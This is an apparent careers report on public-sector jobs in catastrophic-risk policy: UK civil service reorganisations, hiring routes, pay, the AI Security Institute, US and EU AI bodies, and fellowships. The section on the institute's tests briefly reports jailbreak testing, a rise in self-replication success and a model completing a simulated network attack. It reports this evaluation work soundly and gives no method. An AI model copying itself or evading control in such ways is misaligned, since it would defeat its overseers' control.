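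### Britain after the mergers

80,000 Hours published a list of British offices worth joining, but the government has since reorganised many of them.

| Body on the list | Where the work went | Year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Department for International Development | Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office | 2020 |
| Public Health England's emergency work | UK Health Security Agency | 2021 |
| Office for Security and Counter-Terrorism | Homeland Security Group, Home Office | 2021 |
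| Civil Contingencies Secretariat | Resilience Directorate and COBR Unit, Cabinet Office | 2022 |
| Government Office for Science | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) | 2023 |
| Digital policy in the culture department | DSIT | 2023 |
| Nuclear non-proliferation in the business department | Department for Energy Security and Net Zero | 2023 |

The National Security Secretariat, which coordinates security policy across departments, is still in the Cabinet Office under the same name. Before 2020 it had about 200 officials, by 80,000 Hours' estimate, while the Government Office for Science had 80 and the emergency preparedness team at Public Health England had 65.

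Responsibilities are still moving between departments. DSIT (2026) reports that it took over the government's cyber security directorate from the Cabinet Office in June 2025. Six months later it took over severe space weather, meaning solar storms that could damage power grids and satellites, from the energy department. But the security minister, Dan Jarvis, leads the cross-government programme on cyber attacks, according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*. An applicant using a two-year-old list of departments' responsibilities could easily apply to the wrong one.

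The Cabinet Office teams hire mainly generalists, many of them on loan from other departments, because much of the job is getting departments to agree. They also need analysts to write scenarios and estimate likelihoods for the risk assessment.

The UK Health Security Agency employs epidemiologists, microbiologists, doctors, nurses and data scientists. They detect outbreaks, run laboratories and advise local health teams. The health department employs the policy officials and economists who advise ministers on what to buy. The agency is a better place than the department to work on spotting new viruses early, but a worse one for persuading ministers to stockpile masks.

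In October 2026 the government announced a third employer in this field, a £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that another £65 million will go to biological surveillance and medical countermeasures, and that OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in credits for their models. The government has said little about the lab's remit. If the lab has to judge whether those companies' models help people make weapons, the credits will be an awkward source of support.

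Several departments share nuclear work. The Ministry of Defence runs the deterrent and owns the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which employs physicists and engineers to make and maintain warheads. The ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory employs scientists who study chemical and biological weapons, among many other subjects. The foreign ministry's diplomats and lawyers negotiate arms control treaties, and officials in the energy department work on securing nuclear material abroad. Far more people keep the weapons working than negotiate limits on them, so a job in "nuclear policy" may have little to do with lowering the chance of war.

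Specialists from outside government can join at a fairly senior level. Civil Service Careers' *About the Civil Service* advises mid-career scientists and engineers to apply for posts at Grade 7 and above. Most government lawyers work for the Government Legal Department, which assigns them to other departments, so a lawyer cannot always choose to keep working on one risk.

### How the AI Security Institute was built

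In April 2023 the British government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI. It chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the work. At an international summit at Bletchley Park that November, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and its main job is to test the most powerful AI systems, ideally before companies release them.

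In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced a partnership with the defence laboratory. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised the turn towards defence, arguing that weaknesses in AI models could themselves threaten national security. The renamed institute continued to work on systems that escape human control. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

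The institute's first difficulty was hiring. By law, departments must normally appoint people after a fair and open competition, which takes months. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) notes that leading AI researchers are used to starting a job about a week after applying. The law allows exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them, and in 2024 the Commission, which regulates recruitment, piloted a new kind called a "class approval". It approved a type of post and a way of filling it, and let the institute appoint a small number of people on those terms. Candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the appointments, raised the number allowed once it was satisfied, and later offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

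Skipping open competition makes it easier to hire friends, a practice the rules of 1854 were meant to end. The Commission guards against this by monitoring and by publishing the exceptions it approves for senior posts. It judges the pilot a success, but it is assessing its own scheme, and nobody has published a comparison of people hired this way with those hired through open competition.

The process is still short by government standards. Applicants for technical posts send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests, and have two to four interviews, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers*. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for these posts and sponsor their visas, but applicants for policy and operations posts must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Some posts also need security vetting, which usually requires at least two years of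 recent residence in Britain, or ten for the highest clearance.

Most offers for technical posts are between £65,000 and £145,000, made up of a base salary and a "technical talent allowance". The upper end is more than most deputy directors earn but well below what leading AI companies pay. The institute also pays 28.97 per cent of the base salary, but not of the allowance, into a pension, so someone with a base salary of £65,000 gets about £19,000 a year in pension contributions.

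The institute soon had more than 30 technical staff and by 2026 had over 100. Its leaders have included a former head of AI at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and Jade Leung, who previously led OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI. It hires research scientists and engineers to build and run the tests, and policy analysts to explain the results to departments. It also needs programme managers and security staff. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, and Yarin Gal, a research director, have both left.

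DSIT's research budget for the four years to 2029–30 includes £240 million for the institute, or about £60 million a year. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government promised another £120 million in October 2026. If ministers spread the new money over the same four years, the institute will have about £90 million a year.

### What the tests found

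By the spring of 2026 the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models. Its staff try to get a model to help with dangerous tasks in fields such as biology, chemistry and hacking. They also try to "jailbreak" it, which means wording requests to get past its developer's safeguards. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reported weaknesses in every system tested. Some safeguards had become much harder to beat. Jailbreaking one model took experts 40 times as much effort as jailbreaking another released six months earlier.

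Other tests measure skills a model would need to evade human control, such as copying itself to other computers. The success rate on self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. Success in a controlled test does not mean that a model would try to copy itself, or that it could do so on a network with people defending it.

The institute's tests can also underestimate what models can do. In 2026 its researchers found that AI agents can solve harder tasks when given more computing power than tests usually allow. Attackers with money would not be bound by that limit.

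The institute's best-known result came in April 2026, when it tested Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that the institute found Mythos substantially better at cyber attacks than any model it had tested before. According to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

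### Which decisions changed

The AI Security Institute's most direct effect is on AI companies. The government says in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) that the institute helps developers find and fix weaknesses before their systems are in wide use. This is plausible because companies benefit from fixing flaws before attackers find them. But the institute publishes few details of individual flaws, so outsiders cannot tell how serious they were or whether the companies would have found them anyway.

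Ministers have also used its findings. On 15 April 2026, soon after the Mythos test, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders in a letter, *AI cyber threats*, that new models could do work that had previously required rare expertise. The letter probably reached people who would not have read a technical report, though it only gave advice.

In November the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. They also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham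 quoted the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. He said that an agreement on controlling AI would be the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20, the group of the world's largest economies (WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*).

Few teams of this size have had a prime minister organise a year of diplomacy around their subject. The letter may not have changed his mind, since it is dated the day before he spoke and he had been answering questions in Parliament about AI risks since September. But it gave him an official source for a claim he might otherwise have had to attribute to campaigners or the companies. The government has not yet turned the warning into a law or a treaty.

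The institute's main weakness is that it depends on the companies it tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. If companies can refuse, the institute has a reason to stay on good terms with them and may be slower to publish results that embarrass them.

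The institute can also be slow to answer Parliament. In September, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director that it had waited almost two months for him to confirm a meeting.

### The American centre

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists its new tasks, including agreeing voluntary standards with companies, testing models for threats to national security, and looking for hidden flaws in foreign systems. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains that in late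 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

CAISI needs much the same people as the British institute, mainly machine learning researchers and specialists in cyber security, biology and chemistry. Its budget is about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year, including overheads, the whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

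The US centre for AI safety has also had trouble keeping leaders. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press report carried in La Nación, describes a director whom the government hired and fired within days in April 2026, and a successor who resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute now also runs the centre. By August, Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing its test reports.

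A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that CAISSI has a part in that testing, and that three senior CAISSI officials planned to move to the White House. The White House finalised the framework in August but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). So outsiders cannot tell what CAISSI tests for, or whether a bad result would delay a release.

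Some critics fear that officials who answer to the White House will soften their findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. A technical specialist may have to choose between a team in the Commerce Department, which may publish honest results that nobody acts on, and a team in the White House, where advice may change decisions but outsiders can't check it.

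### The European AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, opened its AI Office in 2024 inside its digital department. It planned for more than 140 staff, including technology specialists, lawyers, economists and policy officials. Only some of the office's staff work on dangerous models, because it also promotes AI in industry, robotics and research.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to test it, and restrict a model or remove it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing a request. Developers can legally refuse requests from the British institute.

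Companies can challenge the Commission's use of these powers in the EU's courts, so the office needs lawyers who can build a case as much as engineers who can find flaws in a model. It needs the engineers partly because a judge will want to know how the Commission concluded that a model was dangerous. The British institute has more testers, while the European office has legal powers. Neither arrangement has been running long enough for anyone to say which makes models safer.

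The EU's other offices have less control over the dangers they handle. The Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority, which the Commission created in 2021, buys vaccines and other supplies. The EU's disease control centre in Stockholm employs epidemiologists who advise governments but cannot order a quarantine. European inspectors check civil nuclear material but have no say over France's nuclear weapons, which France alone controls.

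### What happens when a small team disappears

After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the Obama administration set up a directorate for global health security and biodefence on the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and security policy. Its handful of officials had to get the health, defence, foreign and intelligence agencies to prepare for outbreaks together. The council's staff also wrote a 69-page playbook listing the questions to ask and the decisions to make as an epidemic grew.

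In May 2018 John Bolton, then national security adviser, closed the directorate and divided its work among other teams, and its head left the White House. Officials who supported the change said that a merged team continued the biodefence work with less duplication. In early 2020 the administration did not follow the playbook, and said that later plans had replaced it. Nobody can know whether the directorate would have changed the American response to Covid-19, because a president can ignore such a team. But its closure left fewer people in the White House whose main job was to raise the subject of pandemics.

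Congress tried to make the next team harder to close by creating an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy by law in December 2022. The Biden administration opened it the following year. The law required the office to exist, but the president decided whether to staff it, and by mid-2025 the second Trump administration had left it with almost no employees. Gerald Parker, the White House's senior biosecurity official, resigned that July.

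The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Energy Department, maintains American warheads and helps secure nuclear material abroad. Fewer than 2,000 federal officials, including engineers, scientists, contract managers and safety specialists, oversee about 60,000 contractors and a budget of roughly $24 billion. That is more than $12 million per official, though most of the money pays for work that Congress has already specified.

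In February 2025 the government dismissed up to 350 of these officials in a drive to cut federal jobs. Some worked with the Pantex plant in Texas, where contractors assemble and dismantle warheads. Within days the agency reversed all but about 28 of the dismissals, though it had trouble reaching some people because it had already cut off their email. That October it sent about 1,400 staff home without pay during a government shutdown, keeping fewer than 400 at work.

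No accident followed, and contractors did most of the daily work anyway. The lasting damage may be to recruitment. Most of the people dismissed in February were on probation, which in the federal government applies to new recruits and can apply to experienced staff who have just changed posts. The cuts therefore fell mostly on people the agency had recently recruited.

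## How do people enter the British civil service and rise in it?

The British civil service fills most jobs by advertising each vacancy and choosing among the applicants. The best-known way in is the Fast Stream, a graduate scheme for future leaders, which had only 676 places in 2025. Recruits from both routes join the same system of grades.

### Grades and pay

| Grade | Usual work in a policy team | Approximate London salary |
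| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive officer | Organises meetings, answers letters | £30,000–35,000 |
| Higher executive officer | Gathers evidence, drafts briefings | £37,000–43,000 |
| Senior executive officer | Runs part of a policy | £43,000–52,000 |
| Grade 7 | Leads one area of policy, drafts submissions | £57,000–70,000 |
| Grade 6 | Leads several teams or advises as a senior specialist | £69,000–84,000 |
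| Deputy director | Runs a division | £80,000–118,000 |
| Director | Runs several divisions | £100,000–163,000 |
| Director general | Runs a large part of a department | £130,000–208,000 |
| Permanent secretary | Runs the department | £150,000 or more |

These are rounded figures for recent years. Each department sets its own pay for grades below deputy director, so pay for the same job can differ by several thousand pounds between departments. The top four grades make up the Senior Civil Service.

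### How the Fast Stream chooses people

Applicants from outside the civil service need at least a lower second-class degree, and the analytical and science schemes require more, according to the Institute for Government. Existing civil servants can apply to most schemes without a degree.

Applicants register and rank the schemes, which range from diplomacy to property management. In 2025 they listed three or four on average. Applicants for entry in 2026 then took two online tests, one about situations at work and one based on a case study. Those who do well enough go on to an assessment centre, which in recent years has usually been half a day of online exercises modelled on the job, such as writing advice, along with an interview. Some schemes add a final board of specialists. According to Civil Service Careers' *The Civil Service Fast Stream*, new recruits start in September of the year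 after they apply. They take a series of postings in different departments, usually over about three years. Until the early 2010s they spent the whole programme in one department.

The Fast Stream has become much harder to get into. The table combines *Civil Service Fast Stream Recruitment Data 2023* (2024), *Civil Service Fast Stream Recruitment Data 2024* (2024) and the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Fast Stream* (2025).

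| Year | Applicants | Vacancies | Recommended for appointment | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 26,899 | 1,040 | 1,084 | 4.0% |
| 2024 | 44,362 | 915 | 986 | 2.2% |
| 2025 | 72,691 | 676 | 754 | 1.0% |

Most of the fall in the Fast Stream's success rate between 2023 and 2025 came from the extra applicants. If there had been as many applicants in 2025 as in 2023, the rate would have been 2.8 per cent, even with fewer places. But 2023 was an unusually easy year. *Fast Stream gets biggest ever number of applicants* (Markson, 2025) reports that applications had fallen to their 2023 level from 64,697 in 2020. Applicants can find the newest figures in the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Fast Stream* (2026), released on 24 September.

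Chatbots may account for some of the rise in applicants. According to the news aggregator HeadTopics' *Civil Service Bans AI-Generated Applications and Reinstates Face-to-Face Interviews*, officials found that AI tools let people produce hundreds of generic job applications with little effort. If many of the 46,000 extra applicants put in little effort, a serious candidate's chances have fallen less than the overall success rate.

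### Choosing a scheme

| Scheme | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diplomatic and Development | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Government Policy (Generalist in 2023) | 6.4% | 3.7% | 2.1% |
| Science and Engineering | 9.8% | 3.9% | 1.2% |
| Economics | 19.7% | 8.1% | 4.3% |

In 2025 the scheme for operational research, the mathematical modelling of decisions, had the highest success rate, at 6.5 per cent. Cyber Security and the diplomatic scheme tied for the lowest. Risk Management, which had 11 places, accepted 0.6 per cent of applicants.

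These rates exaggerate the differences between schemes, because the Cabinet Office divides the number of people recommended for a scheme by the number who made it their first choice. For operational research, 708 people put it first, but 4,053 listed it somewhere. Dividing by everyone who listed a scheme gives 1.1 per cent for operational research and 0.1 per cent for diplomacy, so the first rate is about 10 times the second, down from about 32 times. The specialist schemes also require particular degrees, so their applicants are a more selected group.

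An economist or statistician is normally still better off applying to their own profession's scheme. Economists estimate the benefits of a mask stockpile, and operational researchers can model how a disease would spread. However, these specialists have less say over the policy itself, which generalists tend to decide. The policy scheme leads more directly to drafting submissions, and had 199 of the 676 places. The diplomatic scheme is the obvious one for someone interested in arms control, but only 28 of the nearly 14,000 people who put it first were chosen, so it is too competitive to depend on.

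Success rates also vary with background. In 2025 the rate was 4.7 per cent for graduates of Oxford and Cambridge, 1.9 per cent for graduates of other universities in the Russell Group of large research universities, and 0.4 per cent for everyone else. White applicants succeeded about twice as often as applicants from ethnic minorities. The figures don't show how much of these gaps comes from the tests and how much from differences in preparation or earlier education.

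Applicants aged 21 to 23 had a success rate of 1.5 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent for those in their thirties. Someone with ten years' experience would usually do better to apply for a post at a grade that matches that experience.

Taking a junior civil service job first does not seem to help much. Internal applicants succeeded 0.6 per cent of the time, compared with 1.1 per cent for outsiders. But the internal applicants were older on average, and within each age group they did about as well as outsiders. Students have better odds on the summer internship programme, which accepted 3.9 per cent of its 7,396 applicants.

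### The Treasury, single posts and short appointments

The Treasury hires some graduates directly as policy advisers, who learn early on how it decides what other departments may spend. LBC's *Treasury scraps numeracy test for candidates to boost diversity* reports that the Treasury dropped a numerical reasoning test for these applicants in 2019, after a review found that it disadvantaged ethnic minority candidates. In 2024 it replaced the verbal reasoning test with one in which candidates rank responses to workplace situations. Several politicians attacked the changes, and the Treasury denied lowering its standards. More ethnic minority candidates passed in 2020, but neither side has published evidence on whether the people hired since then do the job better or worse.

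For a single post, the recruiting team publishes an advert stating the grade and what it will assess. Candidates typically send a CV and short written examples of past work, and a panel scores these and interviews the best. The panel must offer the job to the candidate it ranked first, and it may keep the runners-up on a reserve list for similar posts. The Civil Service Commission (2026) found common misunderstandings of the rules when it audited departments in 2024–25. Irish and Commonwealth citizens can apply for most posts, though departments reserve some sensitive ones for British citizens.

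Departments often advertise vacancies only to existing officials, and the Institute for Government says that recent recruitment freezes have shut out external candidates. It can therefore be sensible to take a suitable post in almost any department, then apply for internal vacancies in the Resilience Directorate or the pandemic teams, though this may mean spending several years on an unrelated subject first.

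A temporary job can also become a career. Romeo, who now heads the civil service, joined in 2000 as a Grade 7 economist on a one-year contract, three months after finishing a master's degree. She told MPs in the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *The work of the Cabinet Office* (2026) that she had been a permanent secretary for nine years before her present job, so she reached the top grade after about 17 years. Few careers go so well, and entering at Grade 7 straight from university is unusual.

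The government has also been making more short appointments for experts. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Move fast, fix things* announced more places for No 10 Innovation Fellows, who bring digital skills into government for a limited time, and new taskforces modelled on the one that bought Covid-19 vaccines. The taskforces can recruit faster than ordinary teams, appoint outside experts for short periods and go straight to ministers when something blocks them. Short appointments suit people with a rare skill and a job to return to. The AI Security Institute has its own arrangements for hiring technical specialists quickly.

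An expert on a short contract may leave before a policy is finished. The vaccine taskforce had a clear product to buy during an emergency, but a plan for the next pandemic needs someone to keep revising it.

### How officials rise

To be promoted, British officials usually have to compete for a vacancy at the next grade up, often in another team. Doing their present job well is not usually enough. Most get only the annual pay award while they stay in post. For example, a higher executive officer who earned £40,000 and got 3 per cent a year would take more than five years to reach £47,000, but could get the same rise immediately by winning a senior executive officer's post.

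A minister's private office is one of the best-known places to gain experience for promotion. A private secretary reads submissions from the whole department, passes on the minister's questions and records decisions. An official who does this for a year or two learns which arguments persuade ministers and meets many of the people who will later be hiring. The hours are long. In *What a performance!*, O'Brien, a Conservative MP and former minister, recalls walking into the Chancellor's private office at one in the morning and finding everyone at work.

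The Treasury and the Cabinet Office offer similar advantages, because their staff deal with many departments and work on large subjects early in their careers. A Treasury official in her twenties may question a health department director about the cost of a vaccine contract. It is unclear how much these posts speed up promotion, because they attract ambitious officials who would probably have done well anyway.

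The centre of government is useful for someone interested in catastrophic risk because several departments have to agree on most work on these risks. But private secretaries have to present the whole department's advice fairly. They can make sure a paper on pandemics reaches the minister in time, but should not push it ahead of papers on cancer.

### What frequent moves cost

In 2024–25, 20.8 per cent of Treasury civil servants left the department or the civil service, according to O'Brien. If everyone were equally likely to leave, a team losing people at that rate would have half its original members after three years and about a tenth after ten. Real teams keep more long-serving members than this because newcomers are the most likely to leave. But the figure omits people who moved to another subject within the Treasury, so knowledge of a particular subject can disappear faster than the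 figure suggests.

Civil Service World's *Civil Service Statistics* (2026) reported that turnover across the civil service had fallen to a five-year low, but that voluntary exits, in which staff accept a payment to leave, had quadrupled. The service could lose more knowledge through these exits than through ordinary turnover, because the payments tend to be larger for people with long service.

Turnover does the most damage in work on rare dangers. A tax official new to a subject can learn from last year's returns and from colleagues who handled them. An official new to pandemic planning may never have seen a pandemic, so much of what they need to know is in old exercise reports or known to people who have moved on. Hallett found that newcomers before 2020 did not know what was in those reports. O'Brien complains that officials he worked with were often replaced just as they were getting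 good at their subject. This is one politician's memory, but it fits the survey in which most policy officials were new to their area.

Romeo traces the idea of the generalist to the 1854 report by Northcote and Trevelyan, which proposed recruiting everyone on the same footing. The Fulton report criticised the "cult of the generalist" in the 1960s, and O'Brien says the cult persists.

Generalists have advantages. An official who has worked in the Treasury, the Home Office and the health department will know whom to ring when an outbreak needs border checks and money for people staying at home. Moving between jobs can also stop officials getting too close to the industries they regulate. But a team with only generalists has nobody who can tell when the experts' advice is wrong.

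An official can avoid part of this trade-off by moving between jobs in the same field. Someone could start on outbreak detection at the UK Health Security Agency, move to vaccine policy in the health department, then to the Treasury team that oversees health spending, and then to emergency planning in the Cabinet Office. Each move might bring a promotion and add to the official's knowledge of pandemics, though vacancies seldom come up in the right order.

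### What the government has decided

In July 2026 Romeo's reform programme, the Future Civil Service, announced that it would scrap Success Profiles, the model departments have used to assess candidates since 2018. The model covers behaviours, strengths, ability, experience and technical skills (Markson, 2026, *Civil service recruitment*). Candidates often have to describe a time they showed a behaviour such as making effective decisions. The Institute for Government calls the model opaque and confusing to outsiders, and wants tests of whether candidates have the skills they claim.

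The replacement will put more emphasis on skills and expertise. According to PoliticsHome's *Government To Overhaul Civil Service Recruitment* (2026), it is likely to be closer to hiring in private companies. This should help an epidemiologist who knows the subject but has never learned how to write the examples, though how much will depend on how panels use the new model.

The government has also begun to reward some senior officials for staying and performing well. For 2026–27 it set aside 1 per cent of the Senior Civil Service pay bill for performance-related salary rises, according to EconoTimes' *UK Civil Service Chief Seeks Pay Reform to Address Staff Turnover* (2026). Spread evenly, that would give someone on £90,000 an extra £900. If only a fifth of senior officials got a rise, the average rise on that salary could be about £4,500, which might be enough to stop them moving for higher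 pay.

Performance pay may work poorly for jobs dealing with catastrophic risk. A manager can see whether an official cut passport delays, but not whether an official's pandemic plan would work until a pandemic happens. It would be fairer to judge the second official on completing exercises, fixing any gaps found and keeping stocks in date.

A rapid review of the Fast Stream's recruitment, training and postings is under way, as is a wider review of the civil service's structure, pay, recruitment and use of AI, due by summer 2027. Dunton (2026), in *Cabinet Office sets out terms of reference for civil service review*, reports that Keir Starmer ordered the wider review shortly before announcing that he would step down as prime minister. According to UA.News' *Antonia Romeo announces changes to UK civil service performance assessment*, his successor, Andy Burnham, supports Romeo's aims, which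 include fewer sideways moves for higher pay, though this does not commit him to any particular recommendation.

### What others have proposed

The Institute for Government says that the Fast Stream is being used to train future leaders, fill vacancies and produce specialists all at once. It recommends making the scheme smaller and explicitly a leadership programme, with better training and higher pay. That would make the Fast Stream more attractive but even harder to enter, and departments would need a separate way to recruit the other graduates they want.

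Civil service leaders are considering a new entry point for people in mid-career, but have not agreed to create one. *Think tank sets out vision for new 'Mid-Career Fast Stream'* (Dunton, 2026) describes a detailed proposal from the think tank Re:State. The scheme would take 50 people a year with at least eight years' experience elsewhere, at Grade 6 on £90,000, more than that grade normally pays. They would spend a year in each of two departments and become deputy directors if they passed a final assessment. Those who failed would leave or stay at Grade 6.

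The scheme could bring in people who have run a laboratory or a large emergency operation. But a central team would choose their postings, so a virologist might spend a year working on prisons. Re:State says the scheme should accept about 4 per cent of applicants, like the Fast Stream, although the Fast Stream's rate had fallen to 1 per cent by 2025.

There are good reasons to doubt that all of this will happen. John Glen, a minister in the previous Conservative government, highlighted a similar idea for a mid-career scheme in a speech to a think tank conference. In 2012 ministers began requiring departments to identify the top 25 per cent and bottom 10 per cent of senior officials, but the government dropped the rule in 2019. Hill (2026), one of the people behind Re:State's mid-career proposal, writes in *Eight ways the Cabinet Secretary could fix Whitehall* that repeated reforms have rarely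 changed much.

### Older advice that no longer holds

80,000 Hours wrote much of its advice on British government jobs before 2020. The government has since reorganised most of the offices it recommended, so its list no longer shows where to apply.

Its readers should also ignore any Fast Stream success rates from before 2024, and any advice to choose the Generalist scheme, which no longer appears among the options. A graduate who wants to work on catastrophic risk should apply elsewhere as well as to the Fast Stream, because a strong candidate can easily fail to get in. Guides to writing Success Profiles examples are still useful, but they will go out of date when the new model arrives.

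## How do people enter policy work in the United States and the European Union?

The United States, like Britain, fills most career government jobs by advertising them and choosing applicants on merit. Some people who work on AI and biosecurity policy in Washington entered through fellowships funded by private donors instead. American career jobs have also become less secure. In June 2026 President Trump made about 8,000 of them at-will, so the government can dismiss the people in them without the usual procedure or right of appeal.

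### Federal jobs and congressional staff

Most federal vacancies appear on the government website USAJOBS and belong to the competitive service. The agency publishes its criteria, rates the applicants and chooses from the best-qualified group. A newcomer with a master's degree typically starts on about $70,000 a year in Washington. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) cites a 2020 estimate that hiring takes an average of 98 days, more than twice as long as in private companies.

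Other posts are in the excepted service, which covers jobs not suited to competitive examination. Government lawyers and lower-ranking political appointees normally join this way. Agencies can also hire people for a fixed term, usually one to four years. This is often a quicker way in for a specialist, but the job does not automatically become permanent.

Members of Congress and congressional committees hire their own staff, without an examination or a common pay scale, and can dismiss them at any time. New staff often begin by answering constituents' calls and letters. Those who become legislative assistants cover several subjects for the member and may draft parts of bills. Someone in their twenties can therefore influence what a law says about vaccine stockpiles sooner than they could in most agencies.

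### The end of the main graduate scheme

For decades the nearest American equivalent of the Fast Stream was the Presidential Management Fellows programme, which placed people with advanced degrees in two-year federal posts that agencies could make permanent. In 2024, 825 of its 7,193 applicants (11 per cent) became finalists, according to a former participant's account in *PMF stories*. Finalists still had to find an agency that would take them.

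Trump ended the programme in February 2025. Fortune (2025) interviewed Jenn Kauffman, a semifinalist with a background in public health, who was still waiting to hear whether she had been accepted. Some serving fellows lost their jobs in layoffs around the same time.

There is good evidence that fellowships like these bring people into government. Linos and colleagues followed 2,141 fellows and finalists from the Presidential Management Fellows and three smaller programmes. In the year after a fellowship ended, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to have a government job than finalists who had not taken part. The gap narrowed over time but lasted at least eight years.

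The programmes did not choose fellows at random, and some finalists missed out because no employer picked them, so part of the gap may reflect existing differences between fellows and other finalists. The study is still more informative than a programme's count of its successful alumni, because it shows what similar people did without a fellowship. Of the finalists who missed out, 57 per cent worked in government at some point.

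Linos told the Harvard Kennedy School that ending the programme would also discourage future applicants by making government look like an unreliable employer. Nobody has measured that effect yet.

### Tech Force

The federal government's newest recruitment scheme, the US Tech Force, is for technologists. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, announced it in December 2025. MeriTalk reported that the program would recruit about 1,000 people, mostly early in their careers, for two years at $150,000 to $200,000 a year. That is at least twice what a new graduate usually earns in a federal job.

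Candidates for Tech Force, a US federal initiative to hire early-career talent, apply once for jobs in many agencies (Federal News Network, *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative*, 2025). The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) assesses them and gives agencies shared lists of people they can hire. It issued the first two lists, of software engineers and data engineers, in March 2026 (Federal News Network, *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates*, 2026), and the first recruits started work in May, according to FedScoop.

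The US Tech Force's hiring target is ambitious compared with earlier efforts. LawAI's *US Tech Force* notes that the Biden administration's drive to hire AI specialists brought in about 250 people in a year, and that the US Digital Corps, a similar scheme for early-career technologists, had 70 fellows in its 2024 cohort.

Most Tech Force recruits will build and modernise computer systems, so the scheme is a poor route to policy work. But an engineer who improved how hospitals report infections could still help detect a pandemic.

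People who want to stay in government after a short scheme need to plan for it. FEDmanager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes* describes research on why technology fellows leave. Programmes advertise a short "tour of duty", and fellows who would like to stay often start looking for a permanent job too late. They should begin six to eight months before the fellowship ends. The researchers relied on LinkedIn and similar sources because the government does not track former fellows.

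### The Horizon Fellowship and TechCongress

Two nonprofits run the fellowships most relevant to AI policy. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks. TechCongress has placed technologists in Congress since 2015. Both pay their fellows, and the host office directs the work. The office gets an expert without using its own salary budget, which probably explains why nearly all fellows find a placement.

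The figures below, including those on results, are the organisations' own.

| | Horizon | TechCongress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Placed so far | More than 80 from 2022, plus a 2026 cohort of 35 | About 140 |
| Length | 6 months for junior fellows, 12 for others, renewable once | 10 to 13 months |
| Yearly rate of pay, early career | $78,000 | $78,000 |
| Yearly rate of pay, experienced | $130,000, or $190,000 and above for senior fellows | $96,750 |
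| What alumni do | Over 90% take full-time jobs in policy or government | About a third each in government, think tanks or charities, and industry |

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* reprints Horizon's call for 2027 applicants. Applicants answer written questions, then go through interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Those selected keep their jobs while training part time from January to March, when they learn how the federal government works and how to write memos. In April and May they approach possible hosts, and most start their placements that summer. Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years' experience and no doctorate, can go only to think tanks. Horizon doesn't require policy experience, but it also runs a faster scheme for people who have it, which places them in the executive branch.

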